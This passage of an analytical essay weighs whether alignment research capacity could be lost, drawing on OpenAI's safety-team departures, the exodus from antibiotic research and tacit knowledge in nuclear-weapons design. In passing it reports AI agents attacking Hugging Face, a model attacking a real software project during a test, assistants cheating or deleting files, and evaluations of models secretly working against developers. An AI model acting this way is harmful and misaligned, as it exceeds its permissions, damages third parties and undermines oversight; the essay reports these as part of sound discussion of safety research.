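Safety researchers kept leaving OpenAI after the team was gone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that the company once had about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work. By August 2024, he said, about 16 were left. He described the departures as uncoordinated, with "people sort of individually giving up." Kokotajlo is a critic of the company and his figures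 are estimates, but the 2025 count of the field independently put OpenAI's technical safety staff at 15.

The field lost much less than OpenAI did, because many of the people who left stayed close to the subject. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, went to Anthropic, though Schulman left for a startup within months. Sutskever founded a new laboratory. Some of those who remained at OpenAI joined teams where they could work on similar projects.

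The episode is weak evidence for the second premise in one respect, because OpenAI closed the team over product priorities and office politics, not because alignment looked easy. The company had publicly called the problem unsolved. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's criticism by describing an approach that relied on rigorous testing of models under development, with much less emphasis on theories about later ones. If a company could drop the work while calling it vital, a run of good audits would make the work even easier to drop.

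### What OpenAI closed and built afterwards

OpenAI has reorganized its safety staff repeatedly since then. Miles Brundage, who led a team called AGI Readiness, left in October 2024, and the company dissolved that team too. A "mission alignment" team, created in September 2024, lasted until early 2026, when OpenAI moved its seven members elsewhere. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's job as promoting the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, so closing it probably reduced technical research very little, although Gizmodo took the team for the successor to Superalignment.

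The changes in summer 2026 went further. The Next Web reported that in July OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one vice president, Mia Glaese, and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists three more departures around the same time, including that of Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. The disbanding came weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

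OpenAI denies disbanding the team that assessed catastrophic model risks. Both sides agree that senior staff now handle biological, cyber and other risks separately, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives a fair argument for this arrangement. A central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, while specialists inside the engineering teams are close to the models. The argument against it is that nobody may see all the risks together.

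Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had been arguing inside the company for models whose reasoning people could still read. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and that it had not punished them for raising concerns. They dispute this. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Public evidence doesn't settle who is right, but either way OpenAI lost three people from a small specialty.

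Over the same months, OpenAI was spending more on safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported on the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August. The 20% figure happens to match the 2023 pledge, but the pledge was for research on systems that did not yet exist, whereas the monitoring is for the agents OpenAI has now.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models during training. The evaluators may see unfinished models, source code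 and training data, which academics usually lack. This could build up alignment research capacity outside the company, though OpenAI controls the access and could end it. In an earlier pilot, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

OpenAI's alignment work therefore hasn't dispersed. Much of it has shifted from future systems to current ones.

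### When a departure is a loss

Whether a departure reduces the field's capacity depends on how easily someone could call the person back and how much of their knowledge would still be useful. As a rough rule, a researcher who has left is still worth

chance of returning when asked × share of skill still current

to the field. Someone whom OpenAI moves to a product team can return as soon as a manager decides it, but gets out of practice in the meantime. Someone who founds a company in another industry may never return.

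Suppose 100 researchers leave, half of them would come back if asked, and half of their specialist skill goes out of date every three years. The field could recover the equivalent of about 40 researchers after one year, 25 after three years, and 12 or 13 after six. The rate at which skill goes out of date is a guess, and some kinds of knowledge may go out of date faster. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in late 2024, several months after the Superalignment team closed. Someone who left alignment that May has never worked with the written reasoning that researchers now rely on to catch misbehavior. Skill in designing careful experiments would last much longer.

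How likely researchers are to return also depends on how many left. A researcher who leaves a team that keeps working can contact former colleagues and rejoin them. If the whole team has left, someone must first find money, model access and a leader the others trust.

### Sensible departures that add up

Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he left his job in December 2025 because there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. He replied to Evan Hubinger's essay on why alignment remains hard by praising Anthropic's researchers, urging them to continue, and suggesting that everyone else do something different. But he added that "if we literally all quit now we'd be in terrible shape." He expected each generation of models to help align the next, leaving people less and less to do.

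Hubinger agreed that the current level of investment was working for current models. But he expected the problem to get substantially harder, and he reported that Anthropic still relied heavily on people to review its models' behavior. The current investment includes the people whom Garriga-Alonso was advising to leave. If they all took the advice, the 2025 count of technical researchers would fall from about 600 to Anthropic's 40, and Anthropic would have few outsiders to check its work. In 2026 an outside group, the UK's AI Security Institute, found Claude Mythos 5 attacking a real software project during a test.

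His own departure may still have been sensible. One person in 600 makes little difference, and one of his former employers, FAR.AI, raised more than $30 million that year and could hire someone else. But every other researcher can reason the same way. If the field could lose 100 of its 600 researchers without harm, each of the 600 could truthfully say that their own departure would do no damage. If they all left for that reason, nobody would remain. This is a coordination problem because the right choice for each person depends on what the others do, and they choose separately.

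Researchers who rely on the same evidence are more likely to leave at the same time. Suppose a field has 600 researchers, and each has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year for private reasons, such as a better offer or a move abroad. About 60 will leave each year, and rarely more than 75, which employers can plan for. Now suppose instead that they all watch the same audits, and that each year there is a 10% chance of results good enough to convince them all to leave. The average is still 60 a year, but in most years nobody leaves, and occasionally everyone does. Real researchers fall somewhere between these extremes because they disagree about what audits show.

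Departures could also discourage further departures. As people leave, those who remain become more valuable, and someone about to resign might notice and stay. But this requires people to know how many have left. Estimates of the field's size are rough and come out only every few years, and few researchers announce that they are changing subject. Funders face a similar difficulty when each assumes that the others will keep paying. Anthropic's managers could use Garriga-Alonso's argument in reverse and cut their team on the grounds that universities and non-profits are covering the subject.

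A fall in applicants would harm the field more slowly than any of this. The most selective fellowships could lose most of their applicants and still fill every place. Quality is more likely to suffer, because the strongest candidates have the most alternatives and would probably be the first to choose another field. Employers might not notice for a year or two, until the new fellows started looking for permanent jobs.

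### Whether product demand would keep the researchers

One objection is that companies need alignment staff whatever researchers and philanthropists think, because an assistant that cheats on its tasks or deletes a customer's files is a bad product. Events in 2026 support this. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company paused some training, paid for more monitoring and opened its systems to outside evaluators. It also had legal and political reasons to do so. California sued the company in November, citing 80 incidents, and OpenAI linked the outside assessments to commitments it had made in a White House accord.

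This kind of demand supports work on failures that a customer, a court or a journalist could notice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes sandboxes, alignment tests before internal use, and monitoring after release. OpenAI's *Safety* news page for October and early November mixes a piece on detecting misalignment with others on protecting teenagers, stopping covert influence operations and launching new models. The company publishes more technical alignment research elsewhere, but the page gives an idea of how many kinds of work "safety" now covers.

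Demand is weaker for alignment work that makes a product worse, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike told Filan that a chatbot that was more aligned but seemed much less capable would struggle in the market. He thought an automated alignment researcher could bear a higher tax because it would only have to be useful to his own team. That was a good reason to build one outside the product teams, but it also meant that no product depended on the Superalignment team's work.

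The dispute over readable reasoning is a recent example. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI changed its models' design to let them think longer before writing each piece of their chain of thought. The change seems to make the models more capable, but it may leave less for people to read. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI's research leaders agreed with the three fired researchers that keeping models readable needs an industry-wide commitment. A company that kept its models readable on its own might fall behind the others.

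Customers don't ask for research on systems that don't exist yet. Hubinger's proposed experiment, training small models on long projects to see whether they develop dangerous goals, would not improve anything a company sells this year. Such work can become useful later. Goldman notes that some of the best ways of controlling today's models came from people who were worried about far more powerful ones. Leike spent four years at DeepMind working on methods that included reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the ones they prefer. That method later became a standard way to train chatbots. But once researchers publish a method, competitors can use it too, so each company has a reason to let another pay for the research.

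Product demand would also be weakest in the situation the second premise describes. OpenAI's new spending followed visible failures. If default training seemed to work for several years, customers would have little to complain about, and a manager looking for savings could reasonably ask what the alignment team was for. A continuing need does not guarantee continuing research. Large drug companies left antibiotic research while doctors still needed new antibiotics.

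## Antibiotic research after the large drug companies left

Bacteria evolve ways to survive antibiotics, so old drugs gradually stop working and doctors need new ones. More than one million people a year die as a direct result of drug-resistant infections, according to the Access to Medicine Foundation's *2026 Antimicrobial Resistance Benchmark*, a periodic review of what drug companies do about antimicrobial resistance (AMR). While resistance was spreading, most of the large companies that had developed antibiotics stopped doing so.

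### When the problem looked solved

Between the 1940s and the 1960s, researchers developed more than 20 new classes of antibiotics. Much of this progress came from a method developed by the microbiologist Selman Waksman. *Current economic and regulatory challenges in developing antibiotics for Gram-negative bacteria* describes how it worked. Many soil bacteria make chemicals that harm their competitors, so researchers isolated soil bacteria, tested whether they stopped other microbes from growing, and turned some of the chemicals into drugs such as streptomycin. In *Breaking through the Wall*, a 2015 report for the German health ministry, Chorzelski, Grosch and colleagues date the belief that medicine could "close the book on infectious diseases" to 1967.

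That belief alone was not enough to disperse the field. Nearly every drug company was still working on antibiotics in the early 1980s, when, according to *Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance*, research was at its height. By then the companies had so many antibiotics that a new one was hard to launch at a profit. A wave of mergers also led companies to close research departments and abandon molecules in development.

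New antibiotics were also getting harder to find. After decades of searching soil bacteria, researchers were finding few new drugs in them. In the mid-1990s researchers learned to read a bacterium's whole genome, and companies hoped to identify proteins the bacterium needed and find chemicals to block them. *Antibiotic Resistance Crisis* reports that these efforts took 10 to 15 years and produced few successful candidates. Researchers have discovered few new classes of antibiotics since 1987. Companies left when antibiotics had become hard to find as well as hard to sell, and the earlier confidence probably played only a small part in their leaving.

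### Why antibiotics earn little

Drug companies usually earn more when more people take their drug. But every use of an antibiotic gives bacteria a chance to evolve resistance, so doctors save new ones for patients whom the older drugs don't help. The older drugs are also cheap and still work for most people. In Germany, 97% of outpatients who take antibiotics get generics, according to European Pharmaceutical Review.

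A hospital benefits from having a last-resort antibiotic available even if it never uses it, much as a town benefits from having a fire brigade, but most health systems pay only for the doses they use. James Anderson makes this argument in Think Global Health's *Vanishing Workforce*. He chairs the AMR Industry Alliance, a coalition of drug companies and trade associations that would profit if governments agreed with him. But Stern, Chorzelski and colleagues (2017) reached a similar conclusion in a follow-up report for the German government, also called *Breaking through the Wall*, which described poor commercial prospects as a major reason for the lack of new antibiotics.

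More than 25 companies have dropped antibiotic research since the 1980s, according to *Antibiotic Discovery and Resistance*. By 2017 only five of the 20 largest drug companies had an antibiotic in development. AstraZeneca announced in 2014 that it would close a research unit in Bangalore, Novartis ended its antibiotic program in 2018, and Johnson & Johnson stopped its research on infectious diseases and vaccines in 2023. Merck agreed in 2014 to buy the antibiotics company Cubist for $9.5 billion, but in 2026 the Access to Medicine Foundation found only two projects in Merck's pipeline, both for the same pneumococcal vaccine.

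### What became of the small firms

Smaller companies took over much of the work. One of them, Achaogen, spent 15 years and nearly $1 billion developing plazomicin, an antibiotic for complicated urinary tract infections. US regulators approved the drug, but the company went bankrupt in April 2019.

Other antibiotic companies failed as Achaogen did. Of 12 companies that had recently developed an antibiotic, seven went under after the drug was approved, according to a 2022 industry report cited in the AMR Industry Alliance's *What happens when the last AMR researcher turns off the lights*. Anderson finds that the companies behind seven of the last ten antibiotics no longer exist, though he includes companies that were bought for low prices. These failures are worse for a field than failures in the laboratory, because investors expect most experimental drugs to fail but expect to make money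 from the ones that succeed.

Many of the remaining small firms have little money in reserve, and some have only one drug. In a 2023 survey by their European association, 54% could not pay for another year of operations. In January 2026 Pulmocide ended a trial of its antifungal medicine. This was the only Pulmocide project that the Access to Medicine Foundation had been assessing, and the foundation dropped the company from its review.

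### How many researchers left

The usual figures come from the AMR Industry Alliance's *Leaving the Lab* (2024), which estimates that there are about 3,000 active AMR researchers worldwide, compared with as many as 46,000 for cancer. It also reports that the number of people publishing on antibiotics and antifungals fell from 3,599 in 1995 to 1,827 in 2020. The alliance lobbies for the payments that these findings support, and the report ends by calling for them.

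Nobody has a list of antibiotic researchers, so the alliance combined three rough estimates.

- It counted the authors of clinical trial papers on these drugs and added an allowance for people working on patents. This gave 2,014 to 3,546 people.
- It repeated the count using only authors with at least three such papers, which gave 821 to 2,353.
- It found 818 research projects in an international database and assumed that each had between one and about ten researchers, which gave 818 to 8,278.

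Averaging the low ends and the high ends gives a range of 1,218 to 4,726, and 3,000 is roughly the middle. The alliance's figure for cancer, however, is the top of a range whose middle is 29,500. Comparing the two middles reduces the ratio of cancer to antibiotics from about 15 to 1 to about 10 to 1. The alliance did not use the project database for cancer, and leaving it out of the antibiotic estimate too makes the ratio between 13 and 14 to 1. Antibiotics are a much smaller field than cancer on any of these counts.

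The fall in the number of authors shows that late-stage research shrank, but it is much weaker evidence that fewer people are able to discover antibiotics. Anderson calls these authors a good proxy for experts in the laboratory, but the alliance counted only papers reporting clinical trials, which test drugs on patients. A chemist who designs new molecules may never be an author on one. When companies have fewer new drugs to test, they run fewer trials and fewer people write them up, even if every chemist is still at work.

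The alliance's study of careers measured dispersal more directly, using the public LinkedIn profiles of 152 people who had worked at six small antimicrobial companies with financial troubles. A quarter of them, 38 people, took their next job in the same field. Another 93 went into other research, 16 left research, and the next step of the remaining five is unclear. The alliance reports that 10% remained in the field after a second job change, but this appears to count everyone who had not yet changed jobs twice as having left. Its chart shows 59 second moves, of which 12, or about 20%, were to antimicrobial work. Because the six companies were in trouble, staff elsewhere may have been more likely to stay in the field.

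Independent counts of antibiotic researchers are scarce. Stern and colleagues, of the Boston Consulting Group, estimated in 2017 that about 500 specialists, not counting PhD students, were active in antibiotic research at some 50 institutions. They said their list of institutions indicated only the order of magnitude. The German Cancer Research Center alone employed more than 800 scientists. The consultants also argued for new public spending, but drug companies had not commissioned the report.

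The alliance's figure is six times as large, mainly because it covers a wider group, including trial specialists, research assistants and doctors who do some research. The alliance listed the consultants' estimate of 500 beside its own three, but its published range can be reproduced only by leaving the 500 out of the average. Including it would have lowered the middle figure from about 3,000 to about 2,350.

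The physician John Rex, an outside expert, called the alliance's findings "profoundly disturbing," according to CIDRAP's *Report warns of 'brain drain' from antibiotic research and development*, but the alliance also thanks him for contributing to the study.

### What went with them

A large drug company keeps a collection of chemicals that it can test against any new target. When the company leaves antibiotic research, it keeps the collection but stops testing it on bacteria, and outsiders seldom get access. Stern and colleagues proposed a shared international collection. One researcher told them that people in the field already knew each other well but lacked shared compounds, shared tests and teams that worked together.

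Antibiotics also require their own kind of chemistry. Gram-negative bacteria, the hardest to treat, have an extra outer membrane and pumps that push drugs back out. A chemical can block an essential protein in a test tube but do nothing to the living cell because it never gets in or is pumped out. Part of an antibiotic chemist's skill is judging which molecules will get in. The consultants wanted the field to develop standard tests for whether they do.

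Small firms have less experience with clinical trials than the companies they replaced, and fewer doctors are training to run them. In 2022, 44% of US training places for infectious-disease specialists went unfilled, about twice the rate for all specialties. The alliance blames pay, since these doctors train longer than general internists but earn slightly less.

Students also need someone to teach them. In *When passion is not enough*, a microbiologist recalls a college where one faculty member taught how bacteria cause disease and left partway through the microbiologist's studies. In graduate school, several respected scientists advised the microbiologist to switch to a more fashionable subject. When a mentor leaves, students lose the chance to gain tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by working alongside someone who has it, and are less likely to join the field.

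### The attempts to rebuild

Stern and colleagues estimated that adding 250 researchers to the 500 they had counted would cost about $25 million a year in salaries and facilities, or $100,000 per researcher. This is little by the standards of drug development, but they expected new research units to need roughly a decade to become fully functional. They also heard that some grants required so much experience in antibiotics that scientists from neighboring fields, who could have joined fastest, could hardly get one.

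CARB-X, a fund backed by the US government and by British and American research bodies and charities, began supporting early-stage projects around 2016. Its first call drew many qualified applications, but it expected to fund only about 5% of the projects that had expressed interest. Decades after the first companies left, people still had more ideas than the fund could pay for, which is evidence against the most pessimistic view of dispersal. CARB-X has since supported several dozen small companies.

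The $1 billion AMR Action Fund started in 2021 to help small companies survive until their drugs could earn money. By September 2024 it had invested in seven companies. Its chief executive, Henry Skinner, told CIDRAP in 2022 that another ten years of starving the field of money would mean "just losing capability."

Both funds pay for development but do nothing about low sales afterward. Britain has tried to fix this with a subscription model, which its National Health Service formally adopted in May 2024. The service pays companies a fixed annual fee for access to certain antibiotics, however many doses doctors use. The drugs under contract include one from Pfizer and one from Shionogi. Since 2021 Pfizer's pipeline has shrunk from 13 projects to eight, none of them a medicine that meets the World Health Organization's (WHO) criteria for innovation. Shionogi also has eight projects, but it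 now has the most innovative pipeline of the large companies. One country's payments are probably too small to determine what a global company does.

Other governments have been slower. In December 2025 the European Union provisionally agreed on a voucher that would reward the developer of a new antibiotic with longer market protection for another of its drugs.

The Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership (GARDP) is a non-profit that develops drugs with companies and runs teaching events for researchers. It worked with Innoviva on zoliflodacin, a new drug for gonorrhea, and recently ended a similar partnership with Venatorx. A decade after CARB-X began, experts were still leaving or retiring, so GARDP scheduled a webinar for September 2026 on how to attract and keep antimicrobial researchers.

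The large companies kept leaving as well. Their antimicrobial projects fell 35% between 2021 and 2026, from 92 to 60, according to the Access to Medicine Foundation's *Thin pipeline, high stakes* (2026). The foundation gives percentage changes for three of the companies, so readers can calculate their 2021 totals.

| Company | Projects in 2021 | Projects in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson | 14 | 5 |
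| MSD (Merck) | 13 | 2 |
| Pfizer | 13 | 8 |
| Sanofi | 6 | 3 |
| GSK, Shionogi and Otsuka together | 46 | 42 |
| All seven | 92 | 60 |

Four companies account for 28 of the 32 lost projects. MSD gave the foundation no information beyond what was public, so MSD's true total may be higher. Excluding MSD, the number of projects fell by 27%. GSK has 30 of the remaining 60 projects, so a change in its strategy could halve what is left.

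The 35% fall leaves out small firms and includes vaccines and antifungals, although Iraola Iribarren (2026), in *Antimicrobial resistance is outpacing the industry's efforts to fight it, report finds*, describes it as a fall in the whole antibiotic pipeline. In 2026 the foundation assessed eight small firms for the first time and found 18 projects, but it has no earlier count to compare them with. CARB-X and similar funds pay mostly for work at small firms, so any success they had would hardly show in the 35%. The schemes have not brought the large companies back, but nobody knows how much further the field would have shrunk if the schemes had not existed.

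### Signs of recovery

New drugs are still arriving. The Access to Medicine Foundation counts three recent approvals with innovative features: GSK's gepotidacin, Innoviva's zoliflodacin and a pill from the small company Iterum. Gepotidacin belongs to the first new class of oral antibiotics for urinary tract infections in decades, according to Oman Observer. Iterum's pill does not meet the WHO's criteria for innovation, but it lets some patients take a type of antibiotic at home that was never before available as a pill. The foundation also lists seven innovative projects that have reached at least mid-stage trials, including gepotidacin and zoliflodacin. Small firms run four of the seven.

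These results show that the remaining researchers are productive, but they are weaker evidence of the field's health today, because a drug can take more than a decade to develop. An approval in 2025 partly reflects decisions companies made around 2010, and the projects companies dropped after 2021 would mostly have reached patients in the 2030s.

Machine learning might replace some of the lost skill. In 2020 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included Jonathan Stokes trained a neural network on about 2,300 molecules whose effect on the bacterium *E. coli* it had measured. The team then used the network to search a library of existing compounds and found halicin, once a candidate diabetes drug. Halicin killed several resistant bacteria in the laboratory and cleared infections in mice. The network had learned from examples a little of what experienced chemists know about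 which molecules harm bacteria.

But researchers still had to grow the bacteria and measure those 2,300 effects, and a promising molecule still needs years of trials before it can be sold. Genome sequencing raised similar hopes in the 1990s, and companies pursued them for more than a decade with little to show for it. Machine learning may do better because models can be trained on tests of whole living bacteria, whereas the genome-based searches started from single proteins. A cheaper way to find antibiotics would not have saved Achaogen, though, because it had already found one.

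### How far the case carries over to alignment

The antibiotic case gives only weak support to the premise that people leave a field when its problem looks easy. Antibiotic researchers lost their market while the need for their work was growing and well known, whereas alignment researchers would lose their funding because the need appeared to have gone. Companies kept their antibiotic laboratories for some 15 years after people began talking about the end of infectious disease, because they could still sell the drugs.

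Alignment researchers could disperse faster than antibiotic researchers did, because their field has no sales to sustain it. If good audit results persuaded its philanthropic donors that the problem was no longer serious, the funding could end within a year or two.

Funding could also return faster for alignment research than for antibiotics. Publicity about resistant infections did not bring the drug companies back, because they would still have lost money. An AI developer with untrustworthy models could not safely sell its product, and OpenAI increased its safety spending within weeks of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Research on failures that customers cannot see is closer to the antibiotic case, because companies have little reason to pay for it until the failures occur.

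The ten-year estimate for rebuilding antibiotic research does not apply directly to alignment research. Alignment researchers do not need to recruit patients or wait for a regulator's approval, and many of their experiments take only weeks. They can copy code and datasets in minutes if somebody has kept them. A new alignment group with experienced leaders could produce useful results in its first year. The time needed to train those leaders would probably delay rebuilding in alignment too, but the antibiotic studies do not measure it separately.

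The career records are the part of the antibiotic case that is most useful for thinking about alignment. The staff of the six failing companies had skills that better-funded fields wanted, and most took their next job outside antibiotic research. Alignment researchers have at least as many alternatives, since the companies building AI products compete for people who can train and test models. An earlier calculation assumed that half of the researchers who left alignment would return if asked. The antibiotic records can't confirm or refute that assumption, because the alliance looked up where people went but did not ask whether they would come back.

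## Tacit knowledge and whether a technology can be uninvented

The third premise in the argument for keeping research capacity is that lost capacity is slow to rebuild. This holds only if researchers have skills that their papers and code don't record. Otherwise, a new team could learn the subject by reading what the old team left behind, and losing the old team would delay the work by a few months.

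### Skills that nobody wrote down

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called this part tacit knowledge. He argued that people know more than they can tell, and gave cycling as one example. A physicist can write down how sharply a rider must turn to correct a lean at a given speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and reading it would not keep a beginner upright.

Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store it, copy it and send it to strangers. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* defines tacit knowledge to include both what people have not written down and what they perhaps cannot. The difference between the two kinds matters for preserving a skill, because a few months of note-taking could save knowledge that people had never recorded.

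In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins published a study of British laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at ordinary air pressure. Published papers described the device, but he found no group that had built a working one from written sources alone. The groups that succeeded had almost always visited a laboratory that already had a working laser. Advice from someone who knew the papers but had never made the laser work was not enough.

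The study covered only a handful of laboratories, and a determined group is more likely both to travel and to succeed, so travel may not have caused the success. The failures are harder to dismiss, because competent physicists had the instructions and still could not get the laser to work.

### The case that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

A skill that passes only from person to person can die out. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that under some conditions people could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. Most writers on nuclear weapons assume this could never happen, and one group of American scholars compared the discovery of the bomb to that of fire. MacKenzie reprinted the article with light edits in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

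They started from the claim that explicit knowledge is safe, short of a social catastrophe, once enough libraries hold it. But tacit skills decay without practice, and they disappear if their holders retire without training anyone. A later generation would still have the diagrams but would not know how to fill the gaps in them. It would have to work out the skill again, with no reason to expect this to be easier the second time, and it might never learn whether it had recovered the old skill or created a different one. Archaeologists who have taught themselves to make Stone Age flint tools face the same uncertainty.

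If making a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge, then a long enough halt in design and production would uninvent the weapon in a limited sense. People could make it again, but they would have to repeat much of the inventing. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested two generations as an illustration of a long enough halt, since no country had stopped for that long and nobody could measure the effect.

The argument depends on whether making a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge, and much of the evidence comes from the beginning of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American program. By early 1943 physicists understood the principle well enough for Robert Serber to teach it to new recruits at the Los Alamos laboratory in five lectures. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, told Edward Teller that the rest would be easy once they had enough plutonium. The first plans for the laboratory called for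 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries, but less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000.

Part of that growth came from an unwelcome discovery about plutonium, which exposed a gap in explicit knowledge. But many of the hardest problems were practical ones in metalworking, explosives and electronics that the physicists had expected to be trivial.

### What the designers told their interviewers

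MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories. By then designers had some of the world's fastest computers and simulation programs, called codes, developed over decades. Their users said the codes left out major pieces of physics. One said they covered at most 95% of the relevant phenomena, and sometimes only 50%. A prediction within 25% of the measured explosive yield counted as pretty good.

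Designers relied on judgment, a feel for which parts of a computer code to trust and which small changes to a weapon mattered. They learned it from senior colleagues and from seeing their predictions fail in nuclear tests. A new designer with a physics background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of about eighty. Another tried to write the knowledge down in a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic."

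Factory work also depended on unwritten skill. In one bonding process, workers had to remove every trace of oxide from a metal surface, and a person watching for the surface to turn shiny and then slightly hazy could judge the result better than any instrument. Designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, were asked 150 to 200 times a month for each type of weapon to decide whether parts with a nick or a scratch were still good enough.

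These witnesses had a motive to claim that only experienced testers can keep weapons reliable. The claim served their interests as testers, and many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that the minority who favored a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have gained by saying that the codes were enough.

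The interviewees had also worked mostly on compact, highly refined weapons, which leave little room for error. A cruder design may need less judgment than their experience suggests.

### Countries that tried to copy the bomb

Other countries' attempts to build the same thing are the best check on the designers' testimony. If explicit knowledge were enough, a country with a good description should have finished much faster than the Americans.

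| Country | Program began | First test | Years | Help from an earlier program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known design to copy |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and equipment, little help with design |

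The Soviet team had a diagram and description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, requested 70 people and was asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number, and he later said his scientists and engineers had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments.

The British had experienced scientists as well as documents. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them wrote a manual from memory that they hoped would spare Britain most of the effort the Americans had needed. Early plans were for an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, including those working on weapons. By 1952 the program had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons, and the team had changed the design it set out to copy. Its members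 knew what the finished bomb should be like, but some of the jobs involved in making it were ones that none of them had done.

Pakistan reportedly received a proven nuclear weapon design from China but still took several years to master part of it. An American official compared the design to a recipe, which doesn't guarantee that the first cake will turn out.

The years in the table measure tacit knowledge poorly. Each country had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, usually a far larger job than designing the weapon, and their budgets and urgency varied. The overseas programs also succeeded at their first test, as far as anyone knows, which weakens the case for a theory that puts so much weight on personal contact. The clearest early failures happened inside the United States. Livermore opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents but poor relations with its staff. Its first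 two tests, in 1953, fizzled, one so badly that the tower holding the bomb was left standing. But Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos, so its failures may be due as much to an untried design as to missing skill.

From the mid-1970s, Iraq tried to make up for its lack of experience in building nuclear weapons by buying specialized equipment from Western companies and collecting the published literature. It had no working weapon by 1991, and inspectors found that its main weakness was a shortage of skilled people. An Israeli air raid in 1981 had also wrecked the reactor it may have been counting on for plutonium.

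MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore qualified their conclusion. Unlike the first builders, later ones would know that a bomb is possible. They could borrow skills from nuclear power and from work with conventional explosives, and perhaps find a cruder route that needs less skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction, because it would slow a country trying to rebuild its weapons, perhaps enough for others to notice before it finished.

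Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, gives tacit knowledge a smaller role, as one of several things that must disappear, along with the materials, the institutions and the meaning people attach to nuclear weapons.

### Successors who trust the simulation

A country could also accidentally lose its skill in designing nuclear weapons, even while keeping its weapons and laboratories. Under a test ban, designers would still have their computer codes but would lose the experience of testing, which had shown earlier designers where the codes were wrong. MacKenzie and Spinardi worried that the next generation would trust the codes too much.

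This had happened once before, when the United States stopped nuclear testing for three years starting in 1958. Senior staff left, and designers came to rely more on their calculations. "Young folks really believe them if the old timers have left," one interviewee recalled. When testing resumed, one test showed that the designers had badly underestimated the effects of aging, and they came to doubt many of the weapons in the arsenal.

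In 1993 Los Alamos gathered 22 current and former members to discuss the laboratory's future. One feared that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons, especially their own designs. Such a loss of tacit knowledge is hard to see from outside, because the institution still gives confident answers and may even give them faster.

In the 1990s, weapons scientists at Los Alamos were compiling an archive of design know-how in secret vaults, the Knowledge Preservation Project, because they feared that knowledge would be gone in ten or 20 years (Los Angeles Times, 1995). The laboratory evidently did not think an archive would be enough, since three decades later an issue of its magazine describes archives alongside new ways of teaching weapons work (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026).

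### A reply from inside Los Alamos

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, argued in 2007 that the uninvention thesis overlooks many of the people who hold the knowledge. Designers hold only part of it. The rest is spread across many specialties, and getting specialists to work together is itself a skill.

He also thought that practice had changed rather than vanished. After testing ended, the United States maintained its weapons through the stockpile stewardship program, which relies on simulation, laboratory experiments and inspection of stored weapons for signs of aging. This inspection, called weapons surveillance, became a larger part of the work.

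The surveillance example shows that engineers who study aging weapons learn things the original designers never needed to know. It is weaker evidence that the old design judgment survived, because inspecting weapons does not give engineers practice in designing them. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where alignment work shifted from systems that did not yet exist to those the company was running.

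Everything Sims described happened in a laboratory that kept its budget and staff. His reply therefore supports the view that a funded institution can adapt, but it also makes losing an institution look worse. If coordination is a skill, a government that rehired all the old specialists would still have to wait while they relearned how to work together.

### Fogbank

An episode at the American weapons plants in the 2000s tested both views. Fogbank is the code name of a material in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. To refurbish the warheads, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons complex, needed more Fogbank, which its predecessors had made in the 1980s.

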